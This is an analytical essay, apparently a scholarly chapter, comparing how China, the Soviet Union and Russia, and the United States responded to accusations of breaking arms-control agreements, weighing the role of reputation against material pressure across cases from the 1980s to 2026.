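China also accepted stricter rules on anti-personnel mines in 1996. A revised protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set manufacturing standards meant to make mines less dangerous to civilians. The Chinese army, which profited from selling mines, bore the costs. In Johnston's account, Chinese negotiators looked for compromises that would spare their country condemnation and protect its image as a responsible power. The concession was limited, since China could keep its mines and the protocol gave states up to nine years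 to meet the main technical standards.

A year later China refused to sign the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether. Johnston discusses both this refusal and China's resistance to criticism of its human rights record as counter-examples. Campaigners and sympathetic governments had promoted the convention outside the established disarmament forums. Ambrosetti takes China's refusal as a sign that pressure is weaker when it comes from outside the kind of intergovernmental negotiation that most states accept. China was also not alone, since the United States and Russia stayed out too. But a total ban would have required its army to give up much more than the protocol did, so the comparison cannot show how much the choice of forum mattered.

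Praise seems to have worked when China had to concede little. In August 1995 the ASEAN Regional Forum, which brings together Southeast Asian states and their security partners, encouraged its members to publish statements of their defence policy. China issued a paper on arms control three months later. Foreign governments welcomed it more warmly than Chinese officials had expected, and Chinese diplomats began to call for a fuller one, which appeared in 1998. Gill and Medeiros found little new information in either paper.

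### Missile and nuclear exports

The effect of reputation is harder to find in China's arms exports, because the United States, which did most of the accusing, tied penalties or rewards to nearly every demand. The longest dispute concerned the M-11, a short-range missile that China had developed for export and that US intelligence believed it was supplying to Pakistan. China gave the missile's range as 280 kilometres, just below the MTCR's 300-kilometre threshold. American officials replied that it could fly further with a lighter warhead.

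| Period | American pressure or offer | Chinese promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–88 | Freeze on easing high-technology sales | No more Silkworm anti-ship missiles for Iran | Chinese help for Iran to make its own version |
| 1991–92 | Sanctions on missile companies over Pakistan | Adherence to the MTCR guidelines | End of the sanctions, then a new charge over M-11 parts |
| 1993–94 | New sanctions, including limits on satellite sales | No exports of ground-to-ground missiles above the MTCR threshold | End of the sanctions, but further aid to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran |
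| 1996 | Threat of sanctions over ring magnets sold to a Pakistani nuclear facility | No help for nuclear facilities outside international safeguards | Compliance, according to the Clinton administration |
| 1997 | Offer of civil nuclear trade before a presidential summit | No new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and no more C-801 or C-802 anti-ship missiles | End of the main sales, with doubts about related technology |
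| 2000 | Waiver of sanctions for earlier missile transfers | No help for other countries developing nuclear-capable missiles | New US sanctions in 2001 over Pakistan |
| 2002 | Sanctions still in force and a summit two months away | Published rules and a control list for missile exports | Continuing disputes over enforcement |

The timing suggests that material costs had a large effect. In 1988, 1992, 1994 and 2000, China made its promises in return for relief from sanctions or export limits. When the United States imposed sanctions in 1993, China denied the charge and threatened to reconsider its 1992 promise. In Downs and Jones's terms, these sanctions were linkage penalties. Gallagher writes that China similarly avoided controversial nuclear deals if the likely cost of sanctions exceeded the profit. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) also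 concludes that American incentives and penalties did much to change Chinese policy over two decades.

China also made several of these concessions in private. Its 1988 and 1997 assurances about anti-ship missiles were confidential, as was its written promise on nuclear cooperation with Iran. A government seeking credit as a responsible power would have wanted to announce them. When China cancelled the sale of two power reactors to Iran, it blamed technical and financial differences, but an American negotiator later described discussions of a face-saving way out of the deal. China may have been protecting its reputation for resolve, as well as its relations with Iran.

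The Iranian nuclear projects also had not clearly broken any rule. The NPT permits peaceful nuclear cooperation under inspection, and international inspectors had found no improper activity in Iran, so China had little reason to fear for its reputation for compliance. But China may not have given up the projects for money either. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that their leaders did so mainly for the sake of relations with Washington, and that the nuclear industry could already buy technology from Russia, France and Canada. A presidential summit offers both status and material benefits, and it is hard to tell which counted for more. The same is true of China's 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft.

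China's sales of anti-ship missiles to Iran come closest to a case of criticism without sanctions. In 1996 the Clinton administration publicly pressed China to stop the sales. It decided against sanctions and argued that the sales endangered Gulf oil supplies that China would need. China promised to stop in September 1997, and the CIA reported the next year that it apparently had. But when China made the promise, senators had already called for sanctions and Jiang was about to visit Washington.

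Reputation had a clearer role in China's decision to join the NPT in 1992. Gallagher notes that Egypt, Vietnam and other developing countries had joined in the 1980s, which made the treaty more legitimate to China and membership more important to China's image. The MTCR had much less of this appeal because it was a group of suppliers to which China did not belong. Medeiros finds that American policy achieved far less on missiles than on nuclear exports. He also reports that Chinese officials saw some of their promises as political commitments that depended on good relations with the United States. American plans for missile defence made them less willing to cooperate.

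Some of China's broken promises may not have been its leaders' decisions. Hameiri and Zeng, in *State Transformation and China's Engagement in Global Governance*, attribute much of China's inconsistent nuclear conduct to conflict and poor coordination within a fragmented state. Gill and Medeiros give examples from the missile trade. Three research institutes short of money developed missiles specifically for export, and officials at a large arms company once told the foreign ministry that raising funds for China's modernisation should come before foreign affairs.

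The ministry had to answer foreign criticism while the companies collected the revenue. Shaming therefore put the most pressure on officials who already had reasons to restrain exports. American sanctions, however, could hurt the aerospace companies directly.

### The 2007 anti-satellite test

On 11 January 2007 China used a missile to destroy one of its old weather satellites, about 865 kilometres above the Earth. The collision created more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track, more than any other event on record. At that height many will stay in orbit for decades. The United States, Japan, Australia, Britain and others protested. China confirmed the test only after twelve days and insisted that the test threatened nobody. The test broke no treaty, but China had long campaigned for a ban on weapons in space, so critics could accuse it of hypocrisy.

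China went on developing the technology, but none of its three best-known later tests destroyed a satellite or left a lasting cloud of debris. In 2010 and 2014 it carried out what it called missile defence tests, and in May 2013 it launched a rocket much higher on what it called a scientific mission. American officials suspected that the 2013 and 2014 launches were tests of anti-satellite weapons.

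Foreign criticism may have changed how China tested, since other governments had complained most about the debris, but it did not stop the weapons programme. The debris also endangered China's own satellites, and after one successful test its engineers had less need to destroy another satellite. The United States had also shown a cleaner method in February 2008, when it shot down a failing satellite at about 250 kilometres, low enough for most of the fragments to fall back within weeks.

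### The nuclear test accusation of 2026

In his speech of 6 February 2026, DiNanno claimed that China had secretly carried out nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for some with yields in the hundreds of tons. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details later that month of the event on 22 June 2020. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a signal of magnitude 2.75 from Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion. He also claimed that the device had produced a nuclear chain reaction, which the test ban forbids. He would not estimate the explosion's size or tell NPR whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

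The test ban organisation, which runs the station, described two very small events 12 seconds apart and said this data alone could not establish their cause. Ben Dando, head of seismology at NORSAR, thought a natural event was still possible, since only one station had recorded the signal, and only weakly. A nuclear test that produced this signal would have had a yield of perhaps tens of tons of TNT, or hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if China had decoupled the explosion.

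Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took the charge seriously. Satellite images show new equipment areas, new housing and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur. China might want to develop low-yield weapons for a limited war or test designs for hypersonic weapons. But the building work cannot prove that it did either. The United States also works underground at its old test site, conducting plutonium experiments that stop short of a chain reaction.

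Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the accusation "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. This counter-accusation was easier to believe because President Trump had announced a few months earlier that the United States was considering a return to testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lin treated a return to testing as shameful conduct by the United States, and did not defend testing as China's right.

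Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that the confidential talks that became known in September also covered the rapid growth of China's arsenal. Neither government has announced an agreement on the monitoring equipment that American officials reportedly proposed.

On 30 September the United States conducted an underground experiment on decoupled explosions, the type that Washington says China carried out, to address a weakness in its accusation. The Straits Times reports that the Energy Department will use the measurements to check its scientific models and refine its detection methods. This could help to identify a future test, and perhaps to reinterpret the signal from 2020, but it cannot supply the recordings from other stations that would have strengthened the original evidence.

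### Isolation, cost and China's growing power

China made its largest concession, ending nuclear testing, when it was the only country still testing and developing states were among its critics. Gill and Medeiros find that China is much less inclined to cooperate without an international consensus. The 2026 accusation came from a single rival and has far less international support.

China's response also depended on how much it would have to give up. Publishing a defence paper required almost no sacrifice, whereas joining the Ottawa Convention would have meant giving up a whole class of weapon. Even an undemanding commitment could fail when it touched on sovereignty. China stopped reporting its arms trade to a UN register for 1997 and 1998, in protest at the United States listing its exports to Taiwan. China apparently preferred looking secretive to accepting a listing that treated Taiwan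 like a country.

China may now be less sensitive to foreign opinion than it was in the 1990s, when it wanted foreign aid, technology and markets and was trying to end its isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal has grown from around 200 warheads in 2019 to about 600, and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030. China has kept building despite American complaints. It also rejected the authority of the tribunal in The Hague that heard the Philippines' case over the South China Sea, although Hameiri and Zeng see signs of both compliance and defiance in its later actions.

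China's denial of the 2026 accusation is poor evidence that it cares less about its image than it used to. In 1996 China admitted that it was testing, so its critics only had to agree that it should stop. DiNanno and Yeaw first have to convince others that a test took place.

The material incentives have changed as well. Japanese grants and American satellites no longer give other governments much leverage over China, so it may be harder to influence even if it cares as much about its reputation as before. A new nuclear test might also be worth more to China than to the United States, which has over a thousand earlier ones to draw on. A better measure of China's concern for its reputation would be its response to an accusation that was backed by strong evidence and accepted by governments in Asia and Africa. China has not faced such an accusation over nuclear testing since 1996.

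## Case histories: the Soviet Union and Russia

Beijing did not publicly admit breaking an agreement in any of the Chinese cases. Moscow has done so twice, over a radar station in 1989 and over biological weapons in 1992. In 1993 it also gave up the most valuable part of a rocket engine sale under American pressure. Since 2014 it has admitted nothing, although many more governments have joined some of the accusations.

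### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles so that neither superpower could expect to attack first and then shield itself from retaliation. Because a nationwide defence needs large radars that take years to build, the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory.

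President Reagan made the charge public in January 1984 in a report to Congress, which found that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). Soviet officials replied that the radar would track objects in space, a purpose for which the treaty allowed radars anywhere. Nobody could hide a building of that size or the direction it faced, so the two governments argued mainly about what it was for. Pike and Rich (1984) reviewed the charges for the Federation of American Scientists and considered the radar an isolated case that negotiators could settle in several ways. When Reagan sent Congress a longer list of violations in December 1985, the Soviet news agency Tass called it an "anti-Soviet song and dance" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*).

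Soviet officials were more candid in private. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar did contradict the treaty, because its antenna faced inland. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes the note, which comes from Katayev's files. The radar was meant for early warning, to close a gap in coverage in the north-east. A lawful site such as Norilsk had harsh weather and no infrastructure, and Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk to save money, according to two former Soviet negotiators whose account Michael Krepon retells in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). The CIA had reached much the same conclusion by June 1986 but kept its report secret. Two years later, twenty senators were still wrongly telling Reagan that the radar was probably meant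 to guide interceptor missiles.

Moscow retreated in small steps. In September 1987 it let American congressmen visit the Krasnoyarsk site, where their party took over 1,000 photographs. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the tour might be Moscow's way to acknowledge a mistake without saying anything. In October, Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantling.

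A month later, six senior Soviet officials signed a memorandum on what to ask for in return, published in translation by the National Security Archive as *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They wanted to trade the Krasnoyarsk radar against two American ones, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment there if both countries stayed in the ABM Treaty for ten years. The complaint about Thule and Fylingdales had some legal basis, because the treaty barred new early-warning radars outside national territory. The United States could defend the two sites only by arguing that it was modernising existing radars.

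The United States imposed no sanctions over Krasnoyarsk, but used other treaties as leverage. According to a briefing paper for President-elect Bush, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Washington had told Moscow it would conclude no further strategic arms agreement until the Soviets corrected the violation. It did not apply this condition to the INF Treaty, which Reagan signed in December 1987 while the radar was still standing. His advisers also considered declaring a "material breach", which would have entitled the United States to suspend the ABM Treaty. Soviet leaders valued that treaty because it restrained the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for missile defences based partly in space.

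This threat was weaker than it looked. Powell's *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, a set of papers prepared for Reagan in July 1988, shows that the president's advisers disagreed and that no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty. Some feared that a declaration without action would signal weakness. Moscow may not have known how weak the threat was. Later that month it offered to dismantle the radar, without repeating its demands about Thule and Fylingdales. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* attributed the offer to the American debate. But the Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, still denied any violation. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that at a treaty review in Geneva soon afterwards, the Soviets refused to take the radar down, and the Americans declared that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible"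 until it was dismantled.

Pride had made the dispute harder to resolve. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the Americans were determined to make the Russians "lose face", and the Russians were just as determined to avoid it. According to another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian, a Soviet official told the American delegation in Geneva that a Kremlin faction strongly opposed demolition. Shultz and Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, discussed more dignified solutions, such as replacing the radar with a space facility. The Office of the Historian's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* lists several. In September 1989 Shevardnadze finally told Shultz's successor, James Baker, that the Soviet Union would dismantle the station completely.

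On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports his argument that the decision would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to START, the treaty on cutting strategic weapons. He said it would also give Moscow "the legal and moral right" to demand answers about Greenland and England. He claimed that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman finds this dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum of November 1987.

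Two of those three reasons concern treaties that the Soviet Union wanted for its security, and the third concerns its standing. Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 cannot explain the concession by itself, because his government defended the radar for four more years. But by 1989 he needed START, and he could give up an unfinished station that his predecessors had chosen. The admission did him little harm. A State Department official called it encouraging, and a commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1989) complained that people had taken it far too calmly. A government that admits what its accusers have already proved has little more to lose and may gain some credit for honesty.

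### The secret biological weapons programme

Reagan's 1984 report also accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme. The accusation was true, and the violation was much more serious than the radar, but the public evidence was poor. The report also claimed that Soviet-supplied toxins, known as "yellow rain", had killed people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Many American scientists rejected this claim, and combining it with the weapons programme charge made both easier to doubt. The United States also suspected that a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk had come from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In September 1988 the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* dismissed the evidence on both yellow rain and Sverdlovsk as "largely discredited", although the Sverdlovsk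 outbreak had in fact come from a military laboratory.

Better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, finds that the Soviet Union created most of the institutes involved after it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention and after the United States had destroyed its own stocks.

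The British and Americans kept what he told them secret and complained in private. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin documents to show how Soviet officials responded. In January 1990, before any protest arrived, the foreign ministry had suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. The ministry withdrew the idea within days.

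On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest about the Soviet biological weapons programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. Baker then raised the matter with Shevardnadze, and President Bush with Gorbachev at Camp David. Officials met in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's answer, which he gave to Baker on 1 August: "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that Baker might have had reason to doubt his honesty over "an unpleasant story".

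Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in these and all the later visits, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). Long negotiations over the details gave the hosts time to clean up. At one institute, officials closed laboratories on the pretext of quarantine. At another, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but their superiors then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts told the visitors that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. The visits made the experts more suspicious.

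The admission came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In January 1992 President Yeltsin spoke of "a lag in implementing" the convention, and in April he issued a decree forbidding work that breached it. In a confidential report, the retired Russian general Anatoly Kuntsevich revealed that the armed forces had developed bombs and rocket warheads to carry germs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Concerned as Russia Balks on Germ Vow*. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the 1979 outbreak there, also acknowledged that military research had caused it, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that June.

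Yeltsin had money to consider as well as his image, because American law allowed aid for dismantling Russia's strategic weapons only if the US president could certify that Russia was committed to complying with arms control agreements. He could also confess with far less damage to his own reputation than Gorbachev, because he was exposing the regime he had replaced. Kuntsevich made the same point when he said that Russia admitted the violations only after "the totalitarian regime collapsed". This case fits Brewster's argument that a new government can escape its predecessor's reputation.

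Russia did not open its military laboratories after the confession. Following further information from defectors and another protest, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's sites. In their communiqué, they promised "unlimited access" to non-military sites, with samples and recordings, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Each visit lasted at most two days, and the parties quarrelled over the boundaries between sites. British and American teams visited four facilities in 1993 and 1994, one of which they had already seen in 1991. They found hardened production buildings and space for weapon-filling lines, but no conclusive proof of whether the programme had ended, and they never entered a military biological site.

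Kelly blames the failure mainly on Russia's refusal to account for its past work or open those sites. Russia's insistence on reciprocity also did a lot of damage. The Soviets had begun demanding return visits in 1990, which turned an investigation of one country into an exchange between equals. Russian teams saw an abandoned American factory from the 1940s and a British company that packaged anthrax vaccine, and could then present their own suspicions as equivalent. The visits also angered the American drug company Pfizer, whose plants the Russians inspected. The drug industry's hostility later contributed to Washington's rejection of the convention's draft verification protocol in 2001.

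The Western governments lost interest too. They had more urgent business with Yeltsin, and the United States never answered the Russian foreign minister's letter of April 1996, the last in the process. Leitenberg concludes that neither Soviet nor Russian leaders were in a hurry to dispose of what remained of the programme. Rissanen (2002) notes in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* that the Bush administration declined to certify Russia's compliance in April 2002, which held up American money for securing Russian weapons. Russia still gave no fuller account, and in 2022 it made its own accusations about laboratories in Ukraine.

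### Rocket engines for India

In 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and the technology to make them. India wanted the engines to launch heavy satellites. The United States argued that the technology could also help India build long-range missiles, and that the transfer went against the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime. In May 1992 it imposed two-year sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency.

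The two governments agreed on what Russia was selling. Russia did not belong to the regime, and its officials said that such engines take too long to fuel to be much use in a weapon. They also suspected the United States of a commercial motive, since an American company had offered India engines too. Yeltsin's critics in parliament accused him of abandoning a valuable contract to please Washington.

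The first sanctions hurt little because Glavkosmos did little business with Americans. In mid-1993, however, Washington threatened wider sanctions on Russian companies. It could also keep Russia out of the market for launching Western satellites, which the Russian space industry badly needed after its state funding collapsed. In July, Russia agreed to sell India finished engines without the technology and to follow the regime's guidelines. That September, the two governments signed an agreement that let Russia launch up to eight more Western satellites into high orbits by the end of 2000. They also agreed to cooperate on a space station, and the United States paid Russia $400 million for joint work in space. Russia joined the regime in 1995.

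Material pressure and rewards are enough to explain this concession. Fourteen months passed between the sanctions and the July agreement, and Moscow conceded once it had an attractive offer. Regime membership gave Russia a place among the established suppliers, which may have appealed to a government that wanted acceptance by the West. But breaking the original contract also damaged Russia's reputation as a reliable supplier to India, one of its best customers. Russia did not perfectly keep the new commitment. In 1998 and 1999 the United States sanctioned ten Russian companies and institutes that it accused of helping Iran with missiles or nuclear technology.

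### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The United States privately raised a suspected breach of the INF Treaty with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public in July 2014. It said that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range above 500 kilometres, the lower limit of the treaty's ban. It did not say which missile, in order to protect its sources. Russian officials said the charge was too vague to answer.

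In late 2017 an American official named the missile as the 9M729. Russia then changed its answer, acknowledging that the missile existed but saying that its range was too short to break the treaty. The United States later explained how it thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty let either side test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In the American account, Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well beyond 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they would give Russia a banned weapon.

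The material consequences for Russia were modest. In December 2017 the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies involved with the 9M729 missile and began research on a missile of its own. European governments had heard the American case since early 2014 but were slow to endorse it. In October 2018 President Trump announced that he intended to leave the treaty. On 4 December, NATO's foreign ministers declared that Russia had fielded the 9M729 in violation of the treaty, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply.

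Russia's defence ministry responded on 23 January 2019 by displaying a launcher and a missile canister outside Moscow and giving the missile's range as 480 kilometres. The United States and several of its allies stayed away, arguing that nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at its canister. The United States wanted Russia to destroy the missiles. It suspended its treaty obligations in February, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

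Russia, for its part, objected to American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland because they used a launcher that, on ships, could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Washington said the land version lacked the necessary equipment and software. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a cruise missile on land from a launcher of the same family. The test did not show that the sites in Europe could fire such missiles, but it made Russia's concern look more reasonable. Putin had also complained since 2007 that the treaty bound only Russia and the United States, while several countries closer to Russia were building the kinds of missiles it banned.

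Krepon connects the missile with Krasnoyarsk, though he labels the idea speculative. He thinks the General Staff resented the INF Treaty as one of Gorbachev's concessions and wanted the weapons back, and that Putin agreed. In both disputes Moscow relied on an implausible cover story. In 1989, though, it wanted to save the ABM Treaty, whereas by 2019 neither government seemed to want the INF Treaty very much, so a threat to end it gave the accuser little leverage. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at his country. If Ukrainian reports of flights of more than 1,000 kilometres are correct, Russia's stated maximum range of 480 kilometres was false.

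### Nerve agents

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a British woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union. Prime Minister Theresa May gave Russia less than two days to explain itself, then expelled 23 Russian diplomats. By the end of March more than 20 other countries had also expelled Russian officials, bringing the total to about 150. The United States expelled 60 of them and added economic sanctions in August.

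Russia expelled a similar number of diplomats in return and denied involvement. Its officials and state media offered explanations that could not all be true: that Britain had staged the attack, that the poison came from the Czech Republic, Sweden or the United States, and that it was not a Novichok. Two men whom Britain had charged with the attack and identified as Russian military intelligence officers said on Russian television that they had gone to Salisbury to see the cathedral.

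Some of Russia's objections were fair. OPCW inspectors had certified in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a formal request for clarification, and May had allowed about one day. British scientists identified the poison but said they had not established where it was made, so the case against Russia relied on intelligence as well as chemistry. In April 2018 the OPCW's 41-member council rejected Russia's proposal for a joint investigation, with six votes for, 15 against and 17 abstentions. Most of the states that abstained were outside the Western alliance, and their opinion may have mattered most to Moscow.

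The next year, Russia and Western countries surprisingly cooperated to add the Novichoks to the convention's schedules, the lists of chemicals that members must declare and allow inspectors to check. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks. Russia made a competing proposal that included another kind of nerve agent. After Russia revised its proposal, the members adopted both by consensus in November 2019, changing the lists for the first time.

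This let Russia look responsible without conceding anything. The convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, and Russia said it had no Novichok programme to declare. By adding agents it associated with Western research, Russia could also suggest that other countries had something to hide. An accuser might still count the new rule as a gain, because a state that later made these agents in secret would break a clearer obligation.

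In August 2020 the opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok nerve agent, and the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on senior Russian officials. Russia said that its doctors had found no poison and that Germany would not share its evidence. In November 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the OPCW council. The defeat lowered Russia's status but had almost no material effect. Because it came after the invasion of Ukraine, members may have been voting on the war as much as on the poisonings. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denied.

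### New START

In the New START dispute, Russia openly stopped carrying out its obligations. The two sides had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. Washington said that nothing prevented them from coming. It formally accused Russia of non-compliance on 31 January 2023, and three weeks later Putin suspended Russia's participation.

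He argued that the United States could not expect to inspect Russia's nuclear bases while seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had struck an airfield for nuclear bombers in December 2022, and he claimed that Western specialists had helped. Russia had also complained for years that it could not check whether the United States had permanently converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data and notifications in return. Russia lost some information as a result, but it had already chosen to do without inspections.

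In *Russia and the Global Nuclear Order*, Grajewski (2024) sees the war in Ukraine as a turning point. Moscow had often kept nuclear non-proliferation separate from its wider quarrels with the West, but now it deliberately linked the two. She also finds that Moscow justified its actions by copying what other nuclear powers had done and accusing them of double standards. Russia withheld compliance with a treaty in 2023 to protest against American policy in Ukraine, whereas the United States had withheld a treaty in 1988 to make Moscow correct a violation.

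Even so, Putin said that Russia would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and launchers, and in September 2025 he offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. New START ended on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep observing the limits. *Arms Control, Allied Assurance, and Russia's War in Ukraine* (Dodge, Payne and Hochberg, 2026) argues that the offer was meant to restrain the United States while Russia went on expanding its arsenal. The limits did suit Russia, which would struggle to pay for an unrestricted arms race. Without inspections, however, the United States could not confirm that Russia was observing them, and in January 2025 it reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

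### Leadership, dependence and stakes

| Case | Public charge | Material pressure or offer | Result | Time from charge to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | January 1984 | No START treaty until it was gone | Admission and dismantling | Nearly 6 years to the admission |
| Biological weapons | January 1984, with private protests from May 1990 | From 1992, aid conditional on compliance | Admission, but military sites stayed closed | 8 years from the public charge, 20 months from the joint protest |
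| Engines for India | May 1992 | Sanctions, then satellite launches and a space station | Sale without the technology | 14 months |
| 9M729 missile | July 2014 | Limits on two companies and a threat to leave the treaty | Denial, and the end of the treaty | 5 years to the treaty's end |
| Nerve agents | March 2018 | Expulsions and sanctions | Denial | No admission |
| New START | January 2023 | Loss of American data | Open suspension | 3 weeks |

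The concessions all came between 1989 and 1995, when Moscow had reforming leaders, needed Western help and was giving up things it could do without. Having a reforming leader does not seem to explain the concessions, because Gorbachev's government gave up the radar and lied about biological weapons within a year of each other, and he wanted good relations with the West in both cases. But everybody could see the radar, and the United States had made giving it up a condition of START. The biological programme was hidden, the protests about it were confidential, and Washington signed START in July 1991 without a confession.

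The larger violation was also more shameful. Yazov did not want to exchange information because it would expose years of false statements, so concern for the Soviet Union's reputation was a reason to keep lying. Accusers who rely on shame face this problem whenever the truth is much worse than the charge. Yeltsin did not have the same reason to lie, since the earlier false statements were not his, but he still could not or would not open the military laboratories. American officials suspected in 1992 that he did not fully control them.

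Moscow's dependence on the accuser explains more. In 1989 and 1993 Moscow knew what it would receive if it gave way. After 2014 Russia was already under sanctions over Ukraine, and nobody offered to lift them in exchange for the 9M729. Conceding would have meant destroying a weapon the army wanted. The only reward would have been a better reputation among governments that already distrusted Russia, which was not worth much, as Guzman's theory would predict.

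Russia also had more to lose in the later cases. The radar was unfinished and the engine technology was a commercial product, whereas the 9M729 was already in service. Admitting to the Salisbury poisoning would have meant admitting that a state agency had attempted murder under the sitting president.

These explanations overlap, and six cases are too few to tell them apart. A reforming leader may seek closer ties with the West, become more dependent on it as a result, and also value the armed forces' projects less. Larson and Shevchenko's account of status fits the same pattern, since a government that wanted to join the Western powers yielded to them and a later one competed against them. But the clearest Russian concession to an accuser, over the engines, can be explained without a theory of status, and losing the council seat did not visibly change Russian conduct.

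## The United States as the accused, and the three powers on the same questions

The United States, alone or with its allies, made most of the accusations against China and Russia, but it has also faced several itself. Its responses help show whether those of China and Russia are specific to their governments or common among great powers.

### Chemical weapons: a late finish

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its members until April 2007 to destroy their stocks, with a possible extension to April 2012. The United States had declared nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and about a tenth remained in Colorado and Kentucky when the final deadline passed. Nobody disputed the breach, because American officials had said in 2006 that they expected to miss the deadline.

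Most of the US delay in destroying its chemical weapons had domestic causes. People living near the depots opposed burning the weapons, and in 1996 Congress told the army to look for other methods, which meant designing and building new kinds of plants. Other governments were lenient. In December 2011, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let the late countries continue destroying their weapons under closer reporting. Russia had little reason to object, since it would miss the deadline too. When Russia finished destroying its stockpile in September 2017, Putin accused the United States of repeatedly postponing its own date.

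The United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition on 7 July 2023, eleven years late. Congress had already written its own deadlines into law, first 2017 and then 2023, so Putin's criticism probably made little difference to the pace. Because the United States was open about the delay, its reputation for compliance suffered less damage. Guzman's theory would predict this, since other governments learn little from a breach they already expect.

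### Russian complaints about launchers

To get below New START's limits, the United States altered 41 B-52 bombers and 56 submarine missile tubes and stopped counting them. Russia complained that its inspectors could not confirm the changes had made the bombers and tubes unusable for nuclear weapons. Washington replied that the alterations met the treaty's terms, and discussed them in the treaty's confidential commission.

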